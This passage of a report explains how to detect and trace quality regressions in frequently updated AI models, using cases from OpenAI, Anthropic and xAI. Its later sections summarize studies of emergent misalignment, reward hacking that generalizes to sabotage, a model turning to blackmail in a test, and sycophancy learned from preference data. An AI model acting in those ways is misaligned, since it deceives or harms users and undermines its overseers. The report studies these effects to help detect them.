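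When Nicholson replaced words in the prompt with synonyms at a temperature of 0, the figures rose to 57 and 27 percent. All these figures compare wording, so two differently worded answers with the same meaning count as different. The results show that a changed answer is not evidence of a changed model, but they don't measure how often a correct answer becomes a wrong one.

How quickly a team can detect a drop in correctness depends heavily on the number of test tasks. If a coding model is given 50 tasks a day and passes half of them, chance alone can move its daily score about 14 points in either direction. Averaging a month of daily runs narrows that to about 2.5 points. *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, a forum post from early 2026 by the user qwesr123, pointed to a tracker by the company MarginLab that showed a statistically significant drop of about 4 percent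 in a month. With 50 tasks a day, a team couldn't tell a drop that small from noise by comparing daily scores.

A team can tell a regression from noise with fewer tasks if it gives both versions the same ones. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes such a test for models that a company has changed to make them cheaper or faster. The test ignores every task on which both versions succeed or both fail. If the new version is no worse, the old version should succeed on no more than about half of the remaining tasks, allowing for chance.

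For example, suppose the old version passes 800 of 1,000 tasks and the new one passes 780. Comparing the totals is inconclusive, because a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 14 percent of the time. But if the versions got different results on only 60 tasks, and the old one passed 40 of those, a split that uneven would arise by chance about 0.7 percent of the time, so comparing the same data task by task gives strong evidence of a regression.

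Paired tests work only where a team can repeat the task. The team can run a user's question through both versions, but it can't know how the user would have reacted to the answer they never saw. Paired tests can therefore speed up the offline part of a release gate, but they can't replace the A/B test.

Repeated runs help separate bad luck from a lasting fault. *EvoMoSkill* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises the written instructions an agent reads before a task. The system tries the original and revised instructions several times each on the same tasks, and one of its checks counts the tasks that succeed in every run with the original and fail in every run with the revision. If a task succeeds 80 percent of the time under both, running it three times with each version instead of once cuts the chance that the check wrongly counts it from 16 percent to 0.4 percent.

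Feng and colleagues also compare each revision with the original's past record, in case the original does badly on the day of the test. Suppose the original has succeeded on a task 80 percent of the time but succeeds only once in today's three runs. A revision that succeeds twice looks better than the original did today, but slightly worse than the 2.4 successes expected from the original's record. A company that updates every few hours has little history for any one version, which is another reason to keep a frozen baseline.

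### Complaints about GPT-6 Astra

Users often report a regression before the statistics show one, and they are sometimes wrong. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations on September 3, 2026, and planned to offer it to all paying ChatGPT users over the following days. By September 15, much of the early praise had turned into complaints that the model had become less intelligent, according to a Chinese technology news report, 快科技's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026). Some users of the Chinese-language service believed OpenAI was routing them to weaker models, while users abroad complained more about failed connections.

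快科技 blamed a shortage of computing capacity and presented a new version of the ChatGPT and Codex app, released that day, as the start of OpenAI's fix. Its report quotes no explanation from OpenAI. Some users said the new version helped, but not completely. Like the earlier complaints that things had got worse, these accounts are users' impressions.

The complaints fit several explanations. OpenAI may have sent some requests to a weaker model. Astra's users in the second week were also a different and much larger group than on the first day, and they may have given it different tasks. By then, early users had probably tried harder problems. 快科技 notes that complaints like these tend to appear within days of every new model, so they are a poor way to tell whether a release got worse.

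Chance also produces many sincere complaints. If a million people each give 20 tasks a week to a model that never changes and fails 10 percent of the time, a typical user will see two failures a week. But in any given week about 11,000 users will see six or more, and many of them will have had a good week just before.

The article recommended an online test in which users prompt the model for random numbers. Each model tends to favor certain numbers, so the answers can be a clue to which model produced them. If many users ran the test and recorded the results, it could support the claim about routing. It couldn't show whether Astra itself had become worse. To check that, someone would have needed to run the same tasks on launch day and again twelve days later.

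Two earlier cases are still reasons to take such complaints seriously. Editor J reports in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* that on May 15, 2026, the head of OpenAI's coding agent Codex acknowledged that two bugs had made GPT-5.5 worse in Codex for the previous 48 hours. A model updated every five hours could receive nine more updates in that time.

The other case, from the autumn of 2025, was less clear. Users increasingly reported that Codex had become worse, while OpenAI's main product metrics and its staff's own experience showed nothing wrong. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how engineers spent a week testing one explanation after another and sorting through more than 100 reports a day. They found no single large fault that explained a steady decline, but they did find several smaller ones, including some older hardware that performed slightly worse and a bug that made the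 model switch languages mid-answer. Users had also begun to connect Codex to more outside tools, and OpenAI's tests favored simpler setups.

The language bug affected less than 0.25 percent of sessions, which helps explain why it didn't show up in the main metrics. Even if every affected user had complained, a 10 percent rate of dissatisfied follow-ups would have risen by about 0.2 percentage points, and an A/B test would have needed nearly 300,000 sessions per group to detect that. A test that counted unexpected language switches directly would have needed about 3,200 sessions per group, assuming such switches almost never happened without the bug. Complaints are therefore often most useful for identifying what to count. After the inquiry began, OpenAI changed its feedback tool so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had run it.

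### Harms that take weeks to appear

Some harms develop too slowly for any short test to detect. A lonely person who comes to rely on a chatbot for comfort may enjoy every conversation and give each one a thumbs-up, but may also be seeing less of their friends after a month. Collecting more conversations from the first five hours would not reveal this.

For harms that develop slowly, time is a bigger obstacle than sample size. Suppose 0.5 percent of people develop an unhealthy reliance within a month on the old version and 0.6 percent do on the new one. By the rule of thumb, detecting that difference takes about 88,000 people per group, which a large service could easily find. But each of them has to stay on one version for the whole month, and with an update every five hours, an ordinary user would go through about 134 checkpoints in four weeks.

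Studies of this kind of harm take weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialize less. The participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have partly caused the heavy use. To learn whether an update increases reliance, a company would have to randomly assign people to the old and new versions and wait about four weeks.

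A long-running holdout is the closest thing to such a study that companies already use. Xu and colleagues found that LinkedIn learned nothing from most of its long-running holdouts, and they recommend running one only when the team knows what it wants to learn. To study emotional reliance, the company would need to survey people at the start and end, since clicks and ratings don't measure loneliness. It would also need a rule for ending the study early, because the version it keeps people on might be harming them.

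The company might eventually find early signs that predict reliance, such as a steady increase in late-night use, and check each update for them within days. It would first have to complete some of the slow studies to learn which signs to trust, and an update could still cause reliance without producing those signs. In the meantime, it could follow volunteers on a frozen checkpoint for three months while the main service kept changing, but this would provide evidence about reliance only for that checkpoint.

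## What happens when several changes overlap

A company can be sure from its data that its service has become worse and still not know why, because it changed several things within a few weeks. Anthropic had this problem with Claude Code, its coding agent, in the spring of 2026.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about Claude Code to three changes in the software and instructions around the model (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, April 23, 2026). The changes also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not the API.

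| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort (high to medium) | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's own tests, medium effort made the model slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium, and the company eventually restored the higher default.

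The bug came from an attempt to save users money. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each new message, so that it can see why it made its previous edits. The service caches recently sent text, which makes follow-up requests cheaper, but clears the cache after a period of inactivity. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the service would have to process all the text again anyway, so Anthropic decided to drop the old reasoning once at that point. Instead, the software dropped it on every later turn and kept only the latest piece. The model became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The repeated deletions also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes led to a seemingly unrelated complaint that usage limits were running out sooner than expected.

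The third change prepared Claude Code for Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. The system prompt gained an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression.

### Why it looked like a general decline

Each change affected a different set of users. The first did not affect users who had set the effort level themselves, and the second did not affect users who never left a session idle for an hour. User reports differed on what was wrong and when it had started, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

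The three changes overlapped little. Lower effort and the bug were both active for only 12 of the 47 days between March 4 and April 20, and for six days in April none of the three was active. But a short overlap can hide the effect of a fix. After Anthropic restored high effort on April 7, people working in old sessions still had the bug for three more days and could reasonably have concluded that effort was never the problem.

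Finding one real cause can also end the search for others too early. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that executives first attributed the complaints to previously announced changes meant to reduce delays and token use. This explanation covered the lower effort setting but not the bug.

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but it had trouble distinguishing the reports from normal variation in feedback, and neither internal use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments helped hide the bug. One, run only internally, changed how the servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The faulty code had also passed human and automated reviews and several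 kinds of automated tests. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The company called stale sessions a corner case, but they were not rare for everyone. In a comment on the case, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the developer Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones.

### A 3 percent drop from one instruction

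Anthropic found the effect of the length instruction by removing lines from the system prompt and running a broader set of evaluations than it had used before the release. One evaluation showed that the instruction lowered performance by 3 percent with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed it on April 20. Anthropic says the instruction hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, so it might do more or less damage in a different prompt.

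The company then promised to run broad evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. More of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. Changes meant for one model would apply only to that model. Any change that might make the model less capable would get wider tests, a waiting period and a gradual release.

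Broader evaluations would probably have caught the length instruction. Using the public version might not have exposed the bug, since the display change hid it there too. None of these measures limits how many changes can be active at once. Waiting periods and gradual releases may increase the overlap because each change takes longer to reach everyone.

### An audit by a user

Some users had tried to find the cause themselves. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) had Claude analyze 6,852 session files, containing almost 235,000 tool calls, saved between January 30 and April 1. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) credits the audit to Stella Laurenzo, an AMD executive according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*.

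The audit found that the model read 6.6 files per edit until February 12, but only 2.0 after March 8. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6 to 34 percent. The audit linked the decline to an update that hid the model's reasoning from users and reached all of these sessions between March 5 and March 12.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, denied that link. He wrote that hiding the reasoning changed only the display, and that an analysis of the saved files could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning because the files no longer contained the hidden text. But he confirmed that two other changes, the lower default effort and adaptive thinking, would have affected how much the model reasoned. Adaptive thinking, in which the model sets how long it reasons, became the default when Opus 4.6 launched on February 9.

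The dates suggest that adaptive thinking deserves more attention than it received. The audit estimates that the typical length of a piece of reasoning had fallen 67 percent by late February, before Anthropic lowered the default effort and before any of the three changes in its April account. Adaptive thinking was introduced early enough to explain that drop, but it arrived with a new model, and the effects of the two cannot be separated using the saved files.

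The user had also gone from running one to three sessions at a time in February to running five to ten or more across ten projects in March. Different tasks and less supervision could have reduced the number of files the model read per edit. The audit is therefore good evidence that behavior in these sessions changed, but weak evidence about why. As InfoQ notes, Anthropic's account fits the reported symptoms but doesn't verify every claim in the audit.

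### Two earlier cases

Anthropic had already dealt with overlapping faults in August and September 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three:

- A routing error involving the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once, affected 16 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour.
- A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted some output from Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.
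- A fault in the compiler, which prepares the model's software to run on those chips, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

When several faults overlapped at Anthropic in 2025, each caused different symptoms on different hardware at a different rate, and the company said the resulting reports "didn't point to any single cause." Its status report, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that one bug affected Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4 and another from August 26 to September 5. By September 9 the company had fixed both but was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. Three days later it announced that it had found the causes of the reported problems. The faults also affected the API, so pinning a snapshot did not protect customers from them.

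xAI found the cause of a much more obvious regression faster. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update at about 11 p.m. on July 7, 2025, accidentally added old instructions to Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Grok began posting antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

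xAI used ablations to identify three lines responsible for the behavior. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct." Another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to echo hateful posts when it should have refused. The search was easier than Anthropic's because the behavior was extreme, started suddenly, and came from text that engineers could remove and test again within minutes.

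Even so, a second change may have contributed to the behavior. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had changed Grok's published instructions over the July 4 weekend and told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect." If removing the old lines stopped the behavior, those lines were necessary for it, but they might not have caused it without the new instruction.

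### Two harmless changes that do harm together

Suppose a company scores its chatbot for faults and blocks any change that raises the score by more than 3 points. One change makes answers shorter, and another makes the model ask fewer clarifying questions. Each raises the score by 1 point. With both, the model more often misunderstands the question, and its answer is too short for the user to notice, so the score rises by 6. The increase is

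*ax* + *by* + *cxy*,

where *x* and *y* are 1 if the change is on and 0 if it is off. Here *a* and *b* are both 1, and *c*, the interaction, is 4. Tests of the separate changes measure only *a* and *b*, so both changes pass. A company that tests adjustments separately and then combines them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, can catch the problem only by testing the combination.

Ablation will reveal the problem after release, but it can mislead engineers about the cause. If they remove only the first change, the score falls from 6 to 1, so that change seems to account for 5 points. Removing only the second gives the same result, so the two effects seem to add up to 10 points, even though the score was only 6.

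*Fair Effect Attribution in Parallel Online Experiments* (Buchholz, Stein and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Amazon, proposes dividing joint effects with Shapley values, a method from game theory. The method averages what each change adds over every order in which the company could have introduced them. In this example, each change adds 1 point if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so each is responsible for 3. This is a fair way to divide responsibility between two teams, but it doesn't help the company choose which change to undo, since undoing either one removes 5 points.

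Ablation can also miss a cause. If two lines in a system prompt both ask for brevity and either is enough to spoil the explanations, removing only one has no effect. An engineer who tests them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither is responsible, and has to remove both at once to find the cause.

### Testing the combinations

Five changes, each on or off, make 32 combinations and ten pairs that could interact. Each further change doubles the number of combinations. When OpenAI investigated complaints about its coding agent Codex in 2025, it removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on or off. Sixty flags allow more than a billion billion combinations. Tibo explains that the team removed the flags to have fewer possible causes to examine.

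A factorial design tests every combination of changes. To measure the effect of one of five changes, researchers compare the average result of the 16 combinations that include it with the average of the 16 that don't. Every run contributes to all five comparisons, and the same data show whether a change has a different effect when another is present.

A fractional factorial design tests only some of the combinations. With five changes, for example, researchers could run only the 16 combinations in which none, two or four of the changes are on. Each change is still on in half of these runs, but the researchers can no longer separate some effects, a problem called aliasing. Here, they cannot distinguish the interaction between two changes from the three-way interaction among the others. They usually assume that the three-way interaction is small.

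Aliasing gets worse with fewer runs. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes a test of four components around a coding agent that used eight of the 16 possible combinations, again those with an even number of components on. In those eight, the first two components match (both on or both off) exactly when the other two match, so the researchers could not tell an interaction between the first two from an interaction between the other two without more runs.

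For prompts and harnesses, the work is mainly running the tests. Testing sixteen combinations on 1,000 tasks each takes 16,000 runs, and even running the tests can be impractical. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports that researchers planned to test 242 configurations of a system that looks up documents before answering, but completed only 167, partly because of limits on how fast they could send requests to the model.

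Changes to training take far more computing to test, because each combination needs its own training run. Engineers can't avoid these runs by switching off part of a finished model. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) cautions that removing a component after training is not equivalent to training a model without it. If each run took one or two days on 256 chips, like a round of training in Han and colleagues' work, 16 combinations would take 16 to 32 days one after another, or up to two days in parallel on 4,096 chips. Testing all 32 combinations would double either the time or the number of chips. A company that updates its weights every few hours would have made many more changes by the time it had the results.

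Researchers therefore tend to run such experiments on small models. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tests five changes to the design and training of small language models. The researchers trained 16 of the 32 possible combinations, each with two random seeds. The largest gains mostly added up. Some smaller interactions appeared with both seeds, so they were probably not chance.

Other results are mixed. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026) reports that the effects of four features in a document-lookup system were mostly additive across all 16 combinations. In the one clear exception, a feature raised the quality score by 0.51 without a second feature but by only 0.27 with it. Interactions were much larger in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which examines improvements that reduce the computation needed to train a model.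 Multiplying their separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but combining them produced only a 7.9-fold improvement.

In both cases, the improvements partly duplicated each other. None of these experiments measured how often two individually harmless updates together make a deployed chatbot worse, so a company can't use them to estimate that risk. They do show that adding up separate test results sometimes gives a badly wrong estimate of the combined effect.

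### Keeping the causes separate

The simplest precaution is to make one change per release, even when the model stays the same. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of the harness for Qwen Code, a coding agent. They kept the model fixed and ran each of 50 programming tasks twice per release. The share of tasks solved varied between 23 and 39 percent, with no significant trend. Two runs of the same release disagreed on about 12 percent of tasks, so noise alone would typically have spread the results of 35 identical releases over about 10 percentage points. The wider range they observed suggests that harness changes also affected performance, although users often blame the model for such regressions.

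One release used 52 percent more tokens per task than the previous day's release and solved no more tasks. It contained six sets of code changes, all of which had passed the project's automated checks. Ben Sghaier and colleagues examined what the changes did and identified two sets as the likely causes. If each set had been released separately, the researchers could have identified the cause directly from the token counts. Because the sets were released together, they would have needed a further test, such as bisection, to confirm the cause.

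Coding agents change too often for this to be easy. The five harnesses in the study averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. Claude Code went from version 2.1.101 to 2.1.116 in the ten days between Anthropic's fix for the bug and its removal of the length instruction. A company could separately release each change that affects what the model reads or how long it reasons, and bundle the rest. In Qwen Code, changes to context management and to the code that communicates with the model were the ones most often associated with worse results.

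Some changes also belong together. A new model may need a new prompt, as Anthropic thought Opus 4.7 did. The company can still test the old and new models with each prompt, which takes only four combinations.

The time needed between releases to keep their effects from overlapping depends on how long a fault takes to appear. A bug that appears only after an hour without activity can't show up in a 30-minute test. A fix needs its own interval too, because it also changes behavior.

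Companies that can't wait to test one change at a time can assign each change to users at random. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (Hosseini, 2026) describes how LinkedIn separates the effects of A/B tests that run at the same time. If the company assigns users to each test independently, some users get neither change, some get one and some get both, so analysts can compare the combinations. In one case, two experiments seemed to be hurting results at the same time. The analysis showed that the main cause was a platform migration, and the company avoided shutting down both experiments.

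A LinkedIn test also shows how analyzing changes separately can mislead. The company tried new messages and new layouts on a page that led people toward a subscription. Analyzed alone, one layout raised conversions by 26.2 percent, but that figure averaged over users who saw different messages, and after the launch everyone would see the same one. With the old message, the layout raised conversions by 48.6 percent. The best message raised them by 62.3 percent with the old layout. Together, the two raised them by 96 percent, less than the sum of their separate effects. Hosseini transformed the underlying measure before reporting it, so the exact sizes matter less than the disagreement between them.

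Hosseini notes that most interactions between experiments are small and recommends this analysis for two or three overlapping tests at a time. With more tests, each combination has fewer users. The method is also less useful for frequent weight updates, because each checkpoint builds on the last.

However often a company updates its models, it needs a record of what produced each response. A useful record would include the model snapshot, system prompt, harness version, effort setting, any active experiments, and the server and type of chip. These details can quickly rule out a suspected cause. When a user sent Anthropic five transcripts with poor answers, bcherny checked the company's logs and found that every request had used high effort, so the lower default effort setting was not the cause. The turns with invented facts contained no reasoning, which suggested that adaptive thinking was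 involved. He suggested turning that mode off. One user then reported a huge improvement, but another still had poor results, so the mode was probably not the whole explanation.

OpenAI used similar records in its Codex investigation. Engineers trained models on the model version, software build, hardware, time of day and other details of users' requests to predict whether those users would keep using Codex. The results gave some support to the finding about older hardware. Because the old versions still worked, the team was also able to rerun its evaluations on every version of the command-line program since 0.40 and on two months of prompt changes. It ruled out the prompt changes as a cause.

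Written records matter more as people write less of the software themselves, because they can rely less on remembering what changed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes about 90 percent of Claude Code and that nobody on the team has a complete picture of the code in mind.

Records cannot separate the effects of changes that always occur together. Opus 4.7 and the length instruction reached Claude Code on the same day, so even a complete log of Opus 4.7 sessions from the next four days could not have shown which of the two made an answer worse. Anthropic had to run the model without the instruction to find out.

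## Tracing a behavior change to its cause in training

Engineers can remove a line from a system prompt and retest the model within minutes, but they can't remove one part of training from the weights this way. If a new checkpoint behaves oddly, the cause may be a reward signal, a group of training examples, or text that an earlier model wrote. OpenAI had to consider all three when its models began to mention goblins.

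### The goblin investigation

In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The company looked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include those words in the search. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. These increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

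GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more often, and a second investigation found that most goblin mentions came from one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose for the model. That personality, Nerdy, had a system prompt that asked for playful language. It accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

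OpenAI then used Codex to compare responses the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. One reward signal, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it tended to score the responses with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets.

The reward could explain why the model mentioned goblins in Nerdy conversations, but the model also mentioned them in other conversations. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, even though the reward applied only with the prompt. The company concluded that the habit had transferred from Nerdy conversations to others.

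It also described a feedback loop. Companies often reuse a model's outputs in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. If some of those outputs mention goblins, the next model learns to mention them more often, and its outputs may become examples in turn. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found mentions of frogs, most of which were legitimate.

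OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. The company added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

### What the comparisons leave open

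OpenAI's data show fairly clearly that goblins were concentrated in Nerdy and that the Nerdy reward tended to favor them. The reward favored the creatures in 76.2 percent of datasets. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that yields this percentage is 21, with the reward favoring the creatures in 16. If the reward were equally likely to favor or disfavor the creatures in each dataset, and the datasets were independent, it would favor them in at least 16 of 21 only about 1 percent of the time.

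It is less clear that the reward caused the habit. The Nerdy prompt itself included an instruction to be playful, and people who chose it may have talked more about games and fantasy. Responses that mentioned goblins may also have been livelier in other ways, and the reward may have favored that liveliness rather than the goblins.

The claim that the habit spread from Nerdy to other conversations is an inference from mentions rising in parallel with and without the Nerdy prompt. Suppose mentions go from 10 to 20 per 1,000 responses with the prompt and from 1 to 2 per 1,000 without it. Spread from Nerdy would produce this pattern, but so would a second reward, or a batch of old model outputs, that doubled mentions everywhere. Similarly, finding goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data shows that the loop could operate, but not how much it added.

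A retraining experiment could settle both questions. OpenAI would go back to a checkpoint from before the Nerdy training and train it four times, with and without the Nerdy reward and, in each case, with and without creature words in the reused outputs, keeping everything else the same. If goblin mentions stayed rare outside Nerdy whenever the reward was missing, the reward caused the spread. If removing creature words from the reused outputs also made these mentions rarer while the reward stayed, the loop contributed.

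OpenAI reports no such experiment. Its fix changed the reward and the data together, so even if a later model stopped mentioning goblins, it would be unclear which change was responsible. The drop in mentions after mid-March doesn't help identify the cause either, because it came from retiring the personality, not from retraining the model.

The interpretability company Goodfire ran a simpler test on open models in *Predictive Data Debugging*. Its researchers added goblins to some of the responses in a training dataset, and the resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, in completely unrelated contexts. A verbal tic can therefore spread far beyond the examples that contain it, which makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible.

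### Small updates with broad effects

Training can spread more harmful behaviors in the same way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reviews the evidence. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to give hostile answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a model that had learned to cheat for rewards on coding tasks became misaligned on six other evaluations, including sabotage. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safety training.

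The effect varies a lot. Dickson trained nine open models on insecure code and found that they gave misaligned answers only 0.68 percent of the time, up from 0.07 percent before training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduces MacDiarmid's experiment with open models and reports severe misalignment on some tests but no consistent effect across all of them. The content of the training data also matters. In Kaplan's experiments, training on subtly harmful medical advice changed two open models far more than training on correct advice did.

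A small amount of data can produce these effects. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained models on 5,900 examples of bad advice. A random 5 percent of them (295 examples) made a model about as misaligned as the full set did, but 1 percent did not. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes a similar experiment, in which researchers trained a model on responses to 10,000 prompts. When the responses to 89 of those prompts came from a different model, the trained model became more likely to resort to blackmail in a contrived test.

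For a small update, the change in a behavior *b* is approximately

Δ*b* ≈ *g*₁*d*₁ + *g*₂*d*₂ + … ,

where *d*₁ is the change in the first weight, *g*₁ is how strongly the behavior depends on that weight, and so on for billions of weights. Suppose the behavior is a hundred times as sensitive to one weight as to another. Moving the first weight by 0.01 then has a hundred times the effect of moving the second by 0.01, though the updates are the same size. A company that knows only that an update was small knows the *d*s and not the *g*s.

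Most small updates may still have small effects. Researchers chose the data in these experiments because they expected it to cause problems, so the results are weak evidence of how often ordinary updates cause problems. But a company that releases small updates can't skip the broad tests on the grounds that it only changed how the model writes code.

The effect of an update can also stay hidden until something else changes. Kaplan trained a reasoning model on medical advice and varied the share that was harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. If a company made such an update in March and lowered the default reasoning effort in April, users would notice the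 problem in April, and engineers would probably blame the effort setting.

### Retraining with one part left out

The most direct way to test a suspected cause is to retrain the model without it. The team starts from the same checkpoint, leaves out the suspected dataset or reward, keeps everything else the same, and measures the behavior in both versions. The team also has to repeat the training with different random seeds, because two runs with otherwise identical settings can produce different models.

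In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) used retraining to find out why OLMo 3 gives in to users who wrongly correct it. OLMo 3 is an open model with published training data and checkpoints. They asked it 1,000 factual questions it could answer, then objected with messages such as "Are you sure?" and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer.

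They began with the saved checkpoints. The rate rose from 12 percent to 32 percent during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one. The next training stage changed the rate little.

Next, they retrained the model on each of the two main parts of the DPO data separately. In one part, GPT-4.1 had picked the better and worse responses from those of many models. Training on this part produced less than half of the increase in sycophancy. In the other part, the chosen response always came from a large model and the rejected one from a small model of the same family. Training on that part produced more sycophancy than training on the full dataset.

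The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one, so Blank and colleagues swapped the labels and trained OLMo to favor the small model's responses. The sycophancy rate fell from 35 percent under the original labels to 0.6 percent. Because both runs used the same text, the direction of the preference must have caused the difference. They then trained 15 models with different pairs of teachers, and the gap in sycophancy between the two teachers explained about three quarters of the variation in the results.

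This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI has for the goblins, but it requires a lot of computing. The four-way goblin experiment with three seeds each would need 12 training runs. If each run took a day or two on 256 chips, like a round of Han and colleagues' training, running them one after another would take 12 to 24 days. Testing individual examples this way is impractical. The DPO data for OLMo 3 contain about 260,000 pairs, so leaving out each pair in turn would take about 30 years at an hour per run.

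Removing data from training can also fail to reveal a real cause. Google DeepMind researchers studied why a Gemini model doubts that the year is 2026. They trained the model on 10,000 prompts with responses from a stronger Gemini model, and the doubts persisted. About 7 percent of the prompts had responses that mentioned a date. When the researchers replaced those responses with ones from other models, the doubts disappeared, but when they deleted the same prompts instead, almost nothing changed.

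The likely reason is that Gemini's other responses carried a weaker form of the same trait, and the model learned it from those once the clearest examples were gone. Replacing the clearest examples instead showed the model the opposite behavior. A company that deletes every training example with a goblin in it could have the same problem, since other examples in the same playful style would remain.

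### Auditing the reward signal

A reward audit takes much less compute because it requires no training. The team collects pairs of responses to the same prompt, one with the suspicious feature and one without, and scores both with the reward model. If the feature makes no difference, the response with it should score higher in about half the pairs. An audit of 1,000 pairs requires 2,000 scores, which a company can compute quickly.

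OpenAI used responses that its model had already written, so each pair could differ in many ways besides the goblin. A stricter audit changes only one feature in each pair. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes such tests on preference models, which often serve as reward models. The models disagreed with the majority of human raters in 39.4 percent of these tests.

Both kinds of audit require someone to suspect a feature first. OpenAI knew which words to look for, but it would not have known what to look for in a new form of flattery. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes software that suggests features to check. From 50 pairs of responses scored by one reward model, the software identified six possible biases, including preferences for redundant detail and for prestigious-sounding language. When the researchers retrained reward models to resist such cues, the models did better on tests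 of reward bias.

An audit shows what a reward favors, which may differ from what the model learns. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tests this on small programming tasks, where a program earns a reward if it passes automatic checks. Some checks were "leaky", meaning wrong programs could pass them. Before training, the researchers had the model write 16 solutions per task and used them to score how leaky each task was. They then used five random seeds to train pairs of models that differed only in whether the checks were leaky or strict.

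The audit's predictions of which tasks would give false rewards had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the actual results (1 would be a perfect match). The leaky checks also gave 8.37 points more reward. But the researchers measured no change in how well the models solved new tasks, at least within 400 training steps. Although the audit had found a real flaw in the reward, a team that blamed that flaw for a drop in coding ability would have been wrong.

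### Estimating the influence of training examples

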